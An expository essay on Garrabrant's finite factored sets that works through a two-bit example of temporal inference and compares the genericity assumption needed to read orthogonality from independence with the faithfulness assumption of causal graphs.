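# Genericity and Faithfulness Assumptions in Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets

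## Finite factored sets and the order they give to variables

A finite factored set is a mathematical structure that records which variables depend on which basic facts. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, introduced it in 2021. He uses it for temporal inference, among other things. Using only the probabilities of a set of possible outcomes, he can sometimes prove that one variable comes before another.

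When two variables look statistically independent, Garrabrant treats them as having no common source and deduces the order of other variables from that. But two variables that share a source can still be independent if the probabilities happen to have exactly the right values. The inference therefore needs the genericity assumption, which is that no such coincidence has occurred. Researchers who use graphs to infer causes from data make a similar assumption, called faithfulness. How much we can trust an inferred order depends on whether the genericity assumption is reasonable.

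### The problem

The starting point is the work of Judea Pearl, who showed how to infer causes from statistics in some cases without an experiment. Pearl's method takes variables and their joint probabilities, and searches for graphs, with arrows from causes to effects, that would produce the observed pattern of independences. Sometimes an arrow points the same way in all the suitable graphs.

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that the conclusions depend heavily on the list of variables, which someone has already chosen and may have chosen badly. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. One can describe the symbol by its number and colour, or by its number and whether it is "bleen" (blue and 0, or green and 1) or "grue" (green and 0, or blue and 1). Both descriptions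 distinguish the same four possibilities, and a bare list of those possibilities gives no reason to prefer colour to bleenness.

Garrabrant therefore begins with a finite set of outcomes and a probability for each, and puts every variable that anyone could define on those outcomes on an equal footing. (Running Pearl's method on all of them at once is no help, since many are deterministic functions of one another.)

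Two bits are enough to see the difference this makes. Let the outcomes be 00, 01, 10 and 11. Write X for the first bit, Y for the second, and V for whether the bits differ, with V = 1 if they do. Suppose that nature draws X and V independently, with P(X=1) = 0.3 and P(V=1) = 0.2, and then sets Y = X xor V, which is 1 when exactly one of X and V is 1. An analyst who knows nothing of this procedure sees only the outcomes and their probabilities:

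| Outcome | X | Y | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

Adding up rows gives P(Y=1) = 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. The analyst can now check each pair of variables for independence. For two-valued variables, it is enough to check one combination of values.

- X and V are both 1 only in outcome 10, which has probability 0.06, and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. They are independent.
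- X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.24, while 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114. They are dependent.
- V and Y are both 1 with probability 0.14, while 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.076. They are dependent too.

Someone given only the variables X and Y could find that they are dependent but not why, because an arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X and a hidden common cause would all explain the dependence. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk, Garrabrant says the obvious next question is whether X is independent of X xor Y. Pearl's method, as Garrabrant describes it, doesn't test this because X xor Y is not one of the given variables.

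### Partitions and factorisations

To treat all variables alike, Garrabrant identifies each variable with a partition, a division of the set of outcomes into non-empty parts that do not overlap. The value of the variable is the part that contains the outcome. X is the partition into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, Y is the partition into {00, 10} and {01, 11}, and V is the partition into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. The four outcomes have fifteen partitions in all, including the constant variable, which has a single part, and the finest variable, which has four parts and so identifies the outcome completely. Relabeling a variable's values does not change its partition.

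A factorisation is a list of non-constant variables such that each choice of one value per variable picks out exactly one element of the set. The variables on the list are its factors. X and V form a factorisation of the four outcomes because each combination of their values picks out exactly one outcome. For example, X = 1 and V = 0 picks out 11. The list X, Y, V is not a factorisation, because no outcome has X = 0, Y = 0 and V = 1.

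This set has only four factorisations. The numbers of values of the factors must multiply to four, so there is either one factor with four values or two factors with two values each. The parts of any one factor must also be equal in size. The four factorisations are therefore the finest variable by itself and the three pairs X and Y, X and V, and Y and V. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one chosen factorisation.

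In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant told Filan that for temporal inference he thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness. If Y is partly a function of X, then X and Y cannot both be factors. Instead, one factor represents whatever goes into X, and another represents the extra randomness that goes into Y once X has its value.

A product distribution is a probability distribution in which the factors are independent, so the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. The distribution in the table is a product distribution if the factors are X and V, since 0.56 = 0.7 × 0.8 and the other rows agree. It is not a product distribution if the factors are X and Y, because outcome 00 would need probability 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.434, or if they are Y and V, because 00 would need 0.62 × 0.8 = 0.496. If the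 finest variable is the only factor, every distribution is a product distribution, because there are no other factors to be independent of.

### History, orthogonality and "before"

The central definition is the history of a variable, which is the smallest set of factors whose values determine its value. If the factors are X and V, the history of X is {X}. The history of Y, the second bit, is {X, V}, since neither factor alone determines Y. A constant variable has an empty history.

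Among the sets of factors that settle a variable's value, there is a single smallest one. To see why, suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, each settle the variable. Take any two elements s and t that agree on the factors common to C and D. Since factor values combine freely, there is an element u that matches s on all of C and matches t on every other factor. The variable has the same value at u as at s, because C settles it. But u also matches t on all of D, so the variable has the same value at u as at t. Hence it has the same value at s and t, which means the factors common to C and D are enough to settle it. Repeating this over finitely many sets leaves one smallest set. The argument can fail for infinite sets, which is one reason the name includes the word "finite". Garrabrant gave Filan the example of an infinite string of bits and the question of whether it contains finitely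 many 1s. Any tail of the string settles the question, but no bit belongs to every tail, so there is no smallest set.

Two further notions come straight from history. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is before Y if every factor in the history of X is also in the history of Y, and strictly before Y if the history of Y has some factor besides. The answers depend on the chosen factorisation:

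| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of V | Strict order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and V | X | X, V | V | X and V before Y |
| X and Y | X | Y | X, Y | X and Y before V |
| Y and V | Y, V | Y | V | Y and V before X |
| finest variable | all of it | all of it | all of it | none |

An equivalent definition of "before" doesn't use histories. X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If the history of X is contained in that of Y, a history disjoint from Y's is also disjoint from X's. Conversely, if some factor is in the history of X but not in that of Y, that factor is itself a variable orthogonal to Y but not to X. Garrabrant regards this as the more philosophical definition, in which one infers time from a pattern of orthogonalities.

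Orthogonality has a conditional form, which corresponds to independence given the value of a third variable. X and V are orthogonal given Y if, for each value that Y can take, the history of X among the outcomes with that value shares no factor with the history of V among those outcomes. Learning the value of Y can tie factors together, so a conditional history must meet two conditions. It must determine the variable among the remaining outcomes, and the new information must not tie any factor inside it to a factor outside. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the framework and illustrates this with two coins that are known to match. Each coin on its own depends on one factor, but given the match, the history of either coin contains both factors. The same happens in the running example with factors X and V. If Y = 0, then X and V are equal, so the two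 are orthogonal without Y but not given Y.

Orthogonality is a structural property, defined without probabilities. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem connects it to data by showing that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every product distribution.

### Models and orthogonality databases

Looking only for a factorisation of the observed outcomes is too narrow, because situations can differ in ways that the outcomes do not show. Suppose someone tosses two coins and reports only the number of heads. There are three possible outcomes, and a three-element set has only the factorisation with a single factor, so it cannot represent the two coins as separate factors.

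A model, in Garrabrant's sense, is a factored set together with a function from its elements to the observed outcomes. Any variable on the outcomes also gives a variable on the elements, whose value at each element is the original variable's value at the outcome the function assigns to that element. Histories, orthogonality and order all refer to the model's factored set.

The simplest model of the running example has the four outcomes as its elements, X and V as its factors, and a function that maps each outcome to itself. Another model has eight elements, with three hidden bits A, B and V as its factors, and its function maps each element to the outcome with X = A xor B and Y = A xor B xor V. With P(A=1) = 0.1 and P(B=1) = 0.25, the chance that X = 1 is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3, and this model yields the same table. The history of X is now {A, B} and that of Y is {A, B, V}, so X is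 still strictly before Y.

A model with a single factor, the finest variable, also reproduces the table. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model of this kind. In it, no two non-constant variables are orthogonal and none is strictly before another, so the probabilities alone do not force any order on X and Y. The order comes from excluding models like this one, in which X and V share a factor and are independent only because of the particular probabilities.

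An orthogonality database excludes them. It is a list of triples of variables. For some triples, the analyst asserts that the first two variables are orthogonal given the third, and for others that they are not. To assert unconditional orthogonality, the analyst uses a constant as the third variable. A model satisfies the database if all the assertions hold in it. The database implies that X is strictly before Y if X is strictly before Y in every model that satisfies the database.

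The running example needs only two assertions, that X is orthogonal to V and that V is not orthogonal to itself. A variable shares no factor with itself only if its history is empty, so the second assertion means that V is not constant. A real distribution would supply many more entries, but these can only shrink the collection of models, so any order that holds in all the models would still hold.

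Showing that an order follows from a database requires a proof, because an analyst cannot check the models one by one. If any model satisfies a database, infinitely many do, since one can always add another coin that the function ignores. Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can decide, in general, if a given order follows from a given database.

### Why X comes before Y

To prove the two-bit case, let h(X), h(Y) and h(V) be the histories of the three variables in an arbitrary model that satisfies the two assertions.

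1. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X, since X = Y xor V. So the factors that settle Y and V together also settle X, which means that h(X) ⊆ h(Y) ∪ h(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so h(X) has no factor in common with h(V). All of h(X) must therefore lie in h(Y), and X is before Y.
3. V is likewise computable from X and Y, so h(V) ⊆ h(X) ∪ h(Y), and by the same reasoning all of h(V) lies in h(Y).
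4. V is not constant, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) and not in h(X). Hence h(Y) is strictly larger than h(X), and X is strictly before Y.

The printed proof has an intersection sign in step 1 where the argument needs a union. The version in the talk has the union.

The proof uses no probabilities and applies to an arbitrary model, so it holds however much hidden structure the model has. The argument is nearly symmetric among the three variables, since each is the xor of the other two. If the database had instead listed Y and V as orthogonal, the same four steps would have put Y before X. Which variable comes last depends entirely on which pair is orthogonal, and the analyst's only reason for choosing X and V is that 0.06 equals 0.3 × 0.2.

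In his other worked example, Garrabrant adds a third bit, Z, and uses conditional orthogonality to derive a longer temporal chain. In the database, X is again orthogonal to V. X and V are also each orthogonal to Z given Y but not without Y, and Y does not determine Z. From this he proves that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z. To show that the database is consistent, he uses a model with twelve elements for eight outcomes. Its third factor has three values, which set Z to 0, to 1, or to the value of Y.

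### What "before" amounts to

In some settings the order matches ordinary time. Garrabrant illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which the states of a cell and its eight neighbours determine whether the cell is alive at the next step. The factors are the initial states of the cells. The history of a cell's state after one step is a square of nine initial cells, and after two steps it is a square of twenty-five. One cell state is strictly before another exactly when it belongs to an earlier step and is close enough for its square to fit inside the other's. Garrabrant compares these histories to the past light cones of physics, the regions from which a signal could have reached a given event.

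The agreement holds for single cells but not for the board as a whole. The complete state of the board at step one depends on every initial cell, as does the complete state at any later step. (Garrabrant tracks only cells that the finite initial board determines.) All these states have the same history, so none is strictly before any other, even though the steps follow one another.

One variable is "before" another if it depends on only some of the basic facts that the other depends on. This is an unusual sense of time. For the coloured symbol, if colour and number are independent draws, then colour is before grueness, and Garrabrant takes this to show that colour is the more primitive concept.

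This order can differ from both clock time and causal influence, as an example with ten envelopes shows. Each envelope contains a number, and the numbers are the factors. Alice ends up knowing the numbers in three envelopes, and Bob ends up knowing all ten. They might peek separately. Alice might look in her three and tell Bob, who then opens the other seven. Or Bob might open all ten and then tell Alice what was in three of them. In every case, the history of Alice's knowledge contains three factors and the history of Bob's contains all ten, so her knowledge is strictly before his. Yet when they peek separately, neither influences the other, and when Bob tells Alice, he learns the numbers first and influences what she knows.

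Garrabrant can accept this result because, as he explained to Filan, he does not think there is anything real about a variable beyond its information content. On that view, "what Alice knows" is the contents of three envelopes, however she came to know them. This will not satisfy a reader who wants "before" to reflect influence between people.

The clash depends on everyone reading and reporting perfectly. If each act of reading or listening has its own independent chance of error, represented by an additional factor, the stories no longer give the same order. If Alice and Bob peek separately, her errors are not part of his history, and neither one's knowledge is before the other's. If Alice tells Bob, her errors affect what he knows, and her knowledge stays strictly before his. If Bob tells Alice, the factor for her mishearing is not in his history, so her knowledge is no longer before his,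 and what Bob knows about those three envelopes is strictly before what Alice knows.

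## From observed independence to orthogonality

The proof that X comes before Y starts from a database that lists X and V as orthogonal, but the analyst has only a table of probabilities in which X and V are independent. Getting from the table to the database takes a further argument, which uses the genericity assumption.

### The inference step by step

Written out in full, the inference from probabilities to order goes like this:

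1. Some model produced the data. There is a factored set with a product distribution on it, and the observed probability of each outcome is the total probability of the elements that the model's function sends to that outcome.
2. If two observed variables are dependent given a third, they are not orthogonal given that third variable in the model.
3. If two observed variables are independent given a third, they are orthogonal given that third variable in the model.
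4. The model therefore satisfies the database that lists every observed dependence as a non-orthogonality and every observed independence as an orthogonality. If X is strictly before Y in all models that satisfy this database, then X is strictly before Y in the model that produced the data.

Step 4 is pure logic. Step 1 asks for very little, because a model with a single factor can produce any distribution at all. What needs defending is the translation of dependence and independence into facts about histories. (Assume that the analyst knows the probabilities exactly. With a finite sample, one would also have to decide whether a small measured dependence is real.)

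### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant bases the translation on his fundamental theorem. Take any finite factored set and any three variables X, Y and Z on it. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for every product distribution P and all values x, y and z,

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z).

This is the usual definition of conditional independence, P(x | z) · P(y | z) = P(x, y | z), with both sides multiplied by P(z)² so that it is defined even when z has probability zero. If Z is constant, the equation reduces to ordinary independence.

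To prove the theorem, Garrabrant represents events as polynomials. Each value of each factor gets its own symbol. An element of the factored set becomes the product of the symbols for its factor values, and the characteristic polynomial of an event is the sum of these products over its elements. For any product distribution, replacing each symbol with the probability of its factor value gives the probability of the event.

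In the running example with factors X and V, let p₀ and p₁ stand for the two values of X, and q₀ and q₁ for the two values of V. Outcome 10, where both X and V are 1, becomes p₁q₁. Some of the events have these polynomials:

| Event | Characteristic polynomial |
|---|---|
| any outcome | (p₀ + p₁)(q₀ + q₁) |
| X = 1 | p₁(q₀ + q₁) |
| V = 1 | (p₀ + p₁)q₁ |
| X = 1 and V = 1 | p₁q₁ |
| Y = 1 | p₀q₁ + p₁q₀ |
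| X = 1 and Y = 1 | p₁q₀ |

The test for independence compares two products of polynomials. For X and V, the first is the polynomial for "X = 1" times the one for "V = 1", and the second is the polynomial for "any outcome" times the one for "X = 1 and V = 1". Both products are the same polynomial, p₁q₁(p₀ + p₁)(q₀ + q₁), so X and V are independent for any choice of probabilities.

For X and Y the two sides differ, and subtracting one from the other leaves

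p₀p₁(q₀ + q₁)(q₁ − q₀).

In the running example, this expression equals 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.126, the difference between 0.114 and 0.24 in the earlier check that X and Y are dependent. The expression is not the zero polynomial, but it equals zero when q₀ = q₁, that is, when V is a fair coin.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction of the proof shows that orthogonality implies independence by sorting the factors into two groups. Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Z, and fix a value z of Z. Put the factors in the conditional history of X on the left and all the others, including those in the conditional history of Y, on the right. By the definition of a conditional history, z constrains the left and right factors separately. The polynomial for z is therefore a product L · R, where L contains only symbols from the left and R only symbols from the right. Adding the condition X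 = x changes only L, to Lₓ, and adding Y = y changes only R, to Rᵧ. The two sides of the independence equation are then (Lₓ · R)(L · Rᵧ) and (Lₓ · Rᵧ)(L · R), which are equal.

The other direction assumes that X and Y are independent given Z under every product distribution. If we replace the probabilities in the independence equation with polynomials, the difference between its two sides is zero for every product distribution. It is therefore zero for any positive numbers substituted for the symbols, since rescaling turns those numbers into probabilities. A polynomial that is zero throughout an open region is the zero polynomial, so the equation holds between the polynomials themselves. Hence, for all x and y, the polynomial for z divides the product of the polynomials for "x and z" and "y and z".

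Polynomials, like whole numbers, factor uniquely into irreducible pieces. Each irreducible piece of the polynomial for z corresponds to a block of factors that z ties together. In the running example, the polynomial for "any outcome" splits into one piece for X and another for V, so this event does not tie X to V. The polynomial for "Y = 1" does not split, because knowing that Y = 1 ties X to V.

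Suppose, for contradiction, that some factor is in both conditional histories, and take the irreducible piece for its block. This piece must divide the polynomial for "x and z" for every x, or the polynomial for "y and z" for every y, because if it failed for some x and also for some y, it could not divide the product of those two polynomials. If it divides the polynomial for "x and z" for every x, then within z the value of X does not depend on that block, so the factor is not in the conditional history of X. In the other case, the same reasoning shows that the factor is not in the conditional history of Y. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the histories share no factor.

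Garrabrant and colleagues give a different proof, which Matthias Mayer, one of the co-authors, developed. It rests on the idea of relevance: a factor is relevant to an event if changing the probabilities of that factor alone can change the probability of the event. Take two product distributions P and Q that differ only in one factor, and let R be their average, which is again a product distribution. If events A and B are independent under P, Q and R, a few lines of algebra give

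(P(A) − Q(A)) · (Q(B) − P(B)) = 0.

So the change from P to Q cannot alter the probabilities of both events. This first step already compares three distributions. Mayer then extends the result to all changes in the factor and to conditional probabilities, and shows that the relevant factors are exactly those in the history.

### The genericity assumption

The theorem concerns all product distributions on a factored set, but the analyst has the image of only one. Garrabrant is therefore only partly right when he opens his account of temporal inference by claiming that, thanks to the theorem, orthogonality "can be inferred from probabilistic data".

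If X and Y are orthogonal given Z in the model, they are independent given Z under every product distribution on it, including the one that produced the data. Observing a dependence between X and Y given Z in that one distribution is therefore enough to show that they are not orthogonal given Z.

An observed independence rules out nothing by itself, because it shows that the equation holds for one distribution, whereas the theorem requires it to hold for every product distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement by showing that independence throughout any non-empty open set of product distributions, however small, implies orthogonality. They call this result strong completeness. An analyst could therefore do without further assumptions if they could vary the probabilities of all the factors slightly in every direction and the independence held each time, but a single table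 of probabilities does not allow this test.

The missing premise is the genericity assumption. Let M be the model that produced the data, and P the product distribution on M. The assumption is that for all variables X, Y and Z on the observed outcomes, if X and Y are independent given Z under P, then X and Y are orthogonal given Z in M. An independence that violates this is accidental. The assumption is step 3 of the inference, stated for a particular model and distribution.

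Whether an independence is accidental depends on the model. In the running example, the independence of X and V is structural if they come from separate random draws, but accidental if both come from a single roll of a four-sided die weighted to give the same table, as in the one-factor model.

The assumption as stated covers every triple of variables on the outcomes, but a particular conclusion may not need all of them. To conclude that X is before Y in the running example, the analyst only needs to be right about X and V.

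Garrabrant does not name this assumption in the 2021 paper. His theorems about order do not depend on it, because they start from a given database and concern the models that satisfy it. The assumption is needed only to fill in the database from probabilities, a step he covers in a few sentences. In a forum reply, he states more explicitly that he has in mind a single distribution in general position.

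Taken literally, general position means that the probabilities satisfy only the equations that the structure forces. The inference requires less than this, because only the equations that express independences matter. The running example satisfies 2 × P(X=1) = 3 × P(V=1), which the structure does not force, but it has no accidental independence if X and V are the factors.

Garrabrant and colleagues come closer to stating the assumption. Their definition of a model requires some product distribution on the factored set to reproduce the observed probabilities, so step 1 of the inference is part of the definition. In the 2021 paper, a model is only a factored set and a function, with no probabilities attached. They also call a model a perfect map of a distribution, relative to a chosen family of variables, if the independences among those variables in the distribution are exactly the orthogonalities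 in the model. When the family contains every variable on the outcomes, the genericity assumption amounts to saying that the true model is a perfect map. They use the definition to compare factored sets with causal graphs, which have a matching theorem that also quantifies over all distributions. They do not propose a procedure for inferring order from data, so they do not need to assume that the true model is a perfect map.

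They do explain the difference between structural and accidental independence, using two fair coins. The first coin is independent of whether the two coins differ, but only because of the exact probabilities. They add that this independence disappears if the first coin shows 0 with probability 51%, but that is the wrong coin. By the polynomial above, with X as the first coin and V as the second, the independence holds for any bias in the first coin if the second is fair. It fails when the second coin is biased and the first is not completely predictable. The mistake does not affect their argument, but it shows how easy it is to misjudge which probabilities an accidental independence depends on.

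### Failures that the data can expose

Garrabrant comes closest to discussing a failure of the assumption in a remark about logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. He had hoped to infer an order among such statements. He writes that a major obstacle is the lack of any reasonable way to handle four equally likely outcomes with factored sets, a case he expects to come up often, at least approximately.

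Orthogonality obeys a rule called composition, which independence does not. If X shares no factor with Y and none with V, then it shares none with the pair. With four equally likely outcomes, X can be independent of Y and independent of V even though Y and V together determine X. In that case, no model can make X orthogonal to Y and to V without also making X orthogonal to itself, which would mean that X is constant.

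Garrabrant and colleagues give the more familiar example of a message encrypted by xor with a key, which is a string of random fair bits. The message is independent of the key and of the encrypted text, but anyone who has both the key and the encrypted text can read it. In their model, the message and the key are orthogonal, while the message and the encrypted text share a factor despite being independent.

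An analyst can therefore sometimes detect a failure of genericity without knowing the true model. If a distribution violates composition, then in every model that could have produced it, at least one of its independences is accidental. A database that lists all of these independences as orthogonalities, along with the observed dependences, has no models. By the definition of inferred order, a database with no models implies both that X is strictly before Y and that Y is strictly before X, so an analyst has to check that some model satisfies the database before trusting anything inferred from it.

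Passing the check is limited evidence. For example, the four-sided die passes it because the model with factors X and V reproduces the die's table exactly.

### Accidental independences have measure zero

For any fixed factored set, the product distributions with at least one accidental independence have measure zero among all product distributions on that set. This corollary of the fundamental theorem is easy to derive, though Garrabrant does not state it. Measure here means ordinary volume, which is length in one dimension, area in two, and so on.

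A factor with k values has k − 1 free probabilities, because its probabilities must add up to one, so each product distribution is a point in a region with finitely many coordinates. If variables X and Y are not orthogonal given Z, then by the theorem the independence equation fails for some product distribution and some values x, y and z. For those values, the difference between the two sides of the equation is a non-zero polynomial in the coordinates. X and Y can be independent given Z only where this polynomial equals zero, and the set of such points has zero volume. A finite set has finitely many partitions, so there are finitely many triples of variables to consider, and the union of their zero-volume sets also has zero volume.

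In the running example, one can find every exceptional point. With factors X and V, a product distribution is a point in a square with coordinates P(X=1) and P(V=1). Four outcomes have 15 partitions, which give 15³ = 3,375 ordered triples of variables, but almost all of these are irrelevant. When every outcome has positive probability, two non-constant variables can be independent only if every combination of their values is possible. With four outcomes, each variable must then divide the outcomes into two pairs, which leaves only X, Y and V. Conditioning on a non-constant variable leaves at most three outcomes in each part. That is too few for independence unless one of the two variables is constant in that part, in which case they are orthogonal anyway.

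That leaves two possible accidental independences inside the square. X and Y are independent if P(V=1) = 1/2, and V and Y are independent if P(X=1) = 1/2. On the edges of the square, X or V takes one value with certainty and is therefore independent of everything, including itself. The exceptional points are those on the two midlines and the four edges. The running example, at (0.3, 0.2), lies on none of them.

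Strong completeness implies that the set of distributions with a given accidental independence contains no open region. The measure-zero result is stronger, since a set can contain no open region and still have positive volume. However, the measure-zero result holds the factored set fixed and considers only the probabilities on it. Whether it gives a reason to believe that an actual distribution has no accidental independences is a separate and disputed question.

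### Without the assumption there is no order

A second derivation shows that the analyst cannot avoid the assumption by using only the observed dependences, even though non-orthogonality follows from them by the theorem without further premises.

The one-factor model, which fits every distribution, also satisfies every non-orthogonality that an analyst could infer from a dependence. Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z. Then for some value z, neither X nor Y is constant on the outcomes where Z = z, because a constant is independent of everything. The model has only one factor, so the conditional history of each variable must consist of that factor. The two histories therefore overlap, and X and Y are not orthogonal given Z, as the database requires.

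In the one-factor model, all non-constant variables have the same history, so a database built from dependences alone never implies a strict order between them. Adding trivial orthogonalities, such as those between a variable and a constant, does not help, because the one-factor model satisfies them too. To infer a strict order, the analyst needs at least one independence that would be accidental under the one-factor model, and must interpret it as an orthogonality.

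Orthogonalities alone are also not enough to infer a strict order. A factored set with a single element has no factors. Every variable on it is constant and every pair is orthogonal, so it satisfies any list of orthogonalities, yet no variable is strictly before another. Inferring a strict order therefore requires at least one entry of each kind. The database for the running example has exactly one of each, so no smaller database could imply a strict order.

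Garrabrant suggests a way to infer order that seems to avoid this conclusion, since it might work even for a distribution with no non-trivial independences. Suppose the true model has n factors with two values each. Its product distributions have n free probabilities, whereas an arbitrary distribution on m outcomes has m − 1. If m is greater than n + 1, the distributions the model can produce form a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all distributions. With three such factors and five outcomes, for example, the surface has at most three dimensions in a four-dimensional space. If the observed distribution lies on such a surface, this could be a clue to the model.

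However, the one-factor model still fits. To reject it, the analyst would have to assume it is no coincidence that the observed distribution lies on the surface. This is the genericity assumption again, applied to a wider class of equations than those that express independence.

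## How the assumption compares with faithfulness in causal graphs

Like Garrabrant, researchers who infer causes with graphs need an assumption to exclude models that can produce any distribution. They use faithfulness, which is more than thirty years old and covers far fewer variables than Garrabrant's genericity assumption.

### Causal graphs and faithfulness

A causal graph has a node for each variable on the analyst's list and an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are the variables you can reach from it by following arrows.

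The Markov condition connects the graph to probabilities by requiring that each variable be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Equivalently, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the graph X → Y → Z, this means P(x, y, z) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y), so X and Z are independent given Y.

Pearl's rule of d-separation finds all the independences that follow from the Markov condition. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable on the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set C of other variables blocks the path if at least one of these holds:

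- some variable on the path is in C and is not a collider
- some collider on the path is not in C and has no descendant in C.

C d-separates the two variables if it blocks every path between them. In the graph X → Y ← V, the empty set d-separates X and V, but {Y} does not. Learning the value of a common effect makes its causes dependent, just as learning Y makes the factors X and V dependent in a factored set.

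Garrabrant and colleagues restate the classical theorem that C d-separates two variables exactly when they are independent given C in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. A single distribution can have further independences that the graph does not imply, and faithfulness is the assumption that the actual distribution has none. Meek (1995) notes in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call such a distribution faithful, Pearl and Verma call it stable, and Pearl calls the graph a perfect map.

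With both assumptions in place, an algorithm can test the data for independences and discard every graph whose d-separations do not match the results. The remaining graphs all imply the same independences, so further independence tests cannot distinguish them. If an arrow points the same way in all of them, the analyst concludes that causation runs in that direction.

### How two effects can cancel

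Suppose that X affects Z both directly and through Y, and that all the effects are linear:

Y = aX + N₁
Z = bY + cX + N₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are noise terms, independent of X and of each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (ab + c)X + bN₁ + N₂. If c = −ab, for example with a = 2, b = 3 and c = −6, X drops out, so X and Z are independent even though X affects Z in two ways. For instance, exercise might lower someone's weight directly and raise it by the same amount by increasing their appetite.

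In this case, an analyst who assumes faithfulness will conclude that Z causes Y, when in fact Y causes Z. X and Z are independent, and Y depends on both. Once Y is known, X determines N₁ = Y − aX, so Z depends on X. These are exactly the independences and dependences that the graph X → Y ← Z implies. *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models* (2012) points out that no independence test can reveal the mistake, because the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph.

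### Measure-zero theorems for graphs

The effects cancel only when c equals −ab exactly. The points (a, b, c) that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved more generally that, for Gaussian variables on any graph, the parameter values that give an unfaithful distribution have measure zero. Meek proved the same for discrete variables.

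In the discrete case, the parameters are conditional probabilities. A variable with k values has k − 1 parameters for each combination of its parents' values, so the graph X → Y on two bits has one for X and two for Y. The proof has the same form as the one for factored sets, with these parameters as the coordinates. So every graph has a faithful distribution, however many values its variables have. Before Meek, this was known only for Gaussian distributions.

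Meek also restates the theorem as a claim that parameters drawn at random from any smooth distribution have zero probability of producing an unfaithful distribution.

Volume can't measure rarity when a distribution has infinitely many free parameters. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) instead measures how close distributions are to one another. Among the distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. A faithful distribution therefore stays faithful under any sufficiently small change, and an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful one faithful. Unfaithful distributions are rare here in a weaker sense than having measure zero, since the complement of an open and dense set can still have positive volume. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) cites both kinds of result when it describes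 faithfulness as generic.

### The parallel

Garrabrant designed factored sets as a counterpart to Pearl's graphs, and the two frameworks match closely:

| | Causal graphs | Factored sets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | listed variables and their joint probabilities | outcomes and their probabilities |
| Structure | graph without loops | factored set with a function to the outcomes |
| Structural independence | d-separation | orthogonality |
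| X comes before Y | arrows lead from X to Y | the history of Y contains that of X |
| Structure that fits any distribution | complete graph | one-factor model |
| Assumption that excludes it | faithfulness | genericity |
| Exceptions, for a fixed structure | measure zero | measure zero |

A complete graph has an arrow between every two variables, always from the earlier to the later in some ordering. It fits any distribution because P(x, y, z) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | x, y) holds for any three variables, and likewise for more. There are n! complete graphs on n variables, one for each ordering, and they all fit equally well, so dependences alone never determine the direction of an arrow. If the data contain an independence, faithfulness excludes every complete graph, because any independence in such a graph would be accidental.

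A complete graph and the one-factor model can each fit any distribution. Each complete graph puts the variables in a definite order, but different complete graphs give contradictory orders. The one-factor model puts no variable strictly before another. The analyst therefore can't infer temporal order from either structure.

The parallel becomes exact once we turn a graph into a factored set. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this is always possible without changing the independences among the listed variables. One way is to use a separate factor for each variable and each combination of its parents' values. The factor settles which value the variable takes if its parents have those values. For two bits and the graph X → Y, there are three factors:

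- X itself
- Y₀, the value that Y takes if X = 0
- Y₁, the value that Y takes if X = 1.

The factored set has eight elements, and a function maps each to one of the four outcomes. Its product distributions have three free probabilities, the same parameters that Meek counts, and they reproduce every distribution that fits the graph. For the listed variables, d-separation and orthogonality coincide because each is equivalent to independence in all of these distributions. Faithfulness is the genericity assumption restricted to those variables.

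### Why genericity is the stronger assumption

Without that restriction, the genericity assumption covers far more than faithfulness does. With three bits, an analyst who uses graphs has three variables and must assume faithfulness for nine possible independence statements, including those that treat two bits as a pair. The eight possible outcomes of those bits have 4,140 partitions, and the genericity assumption covers all of the roughly 71 billion ordered triples of partitions. Most of these triples are trivial or could never be independent, but the rest still far outnumber the nine statements.

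A distribution can therefore be faithful without being generic, and the running example can be read this way. Suppose that its table really came from the graph X → Y, with the three factors X, Y₀ and Y₁. The table gives

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.2
P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8

X and Y are dependent, as they should be if an arrow connects them, so the distribution is faithful. The variable V indicates whether X and Y differ. It equals Y₀ when X = 0 and the opposite of Y₁ when X = 1, so its history contains all three factors. X and V are not orthogonal, because they share the factor X. They are independent only because the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 1. Faithfulness allows this coincidence because V is not one of the listed variables, while genericity rules it out.

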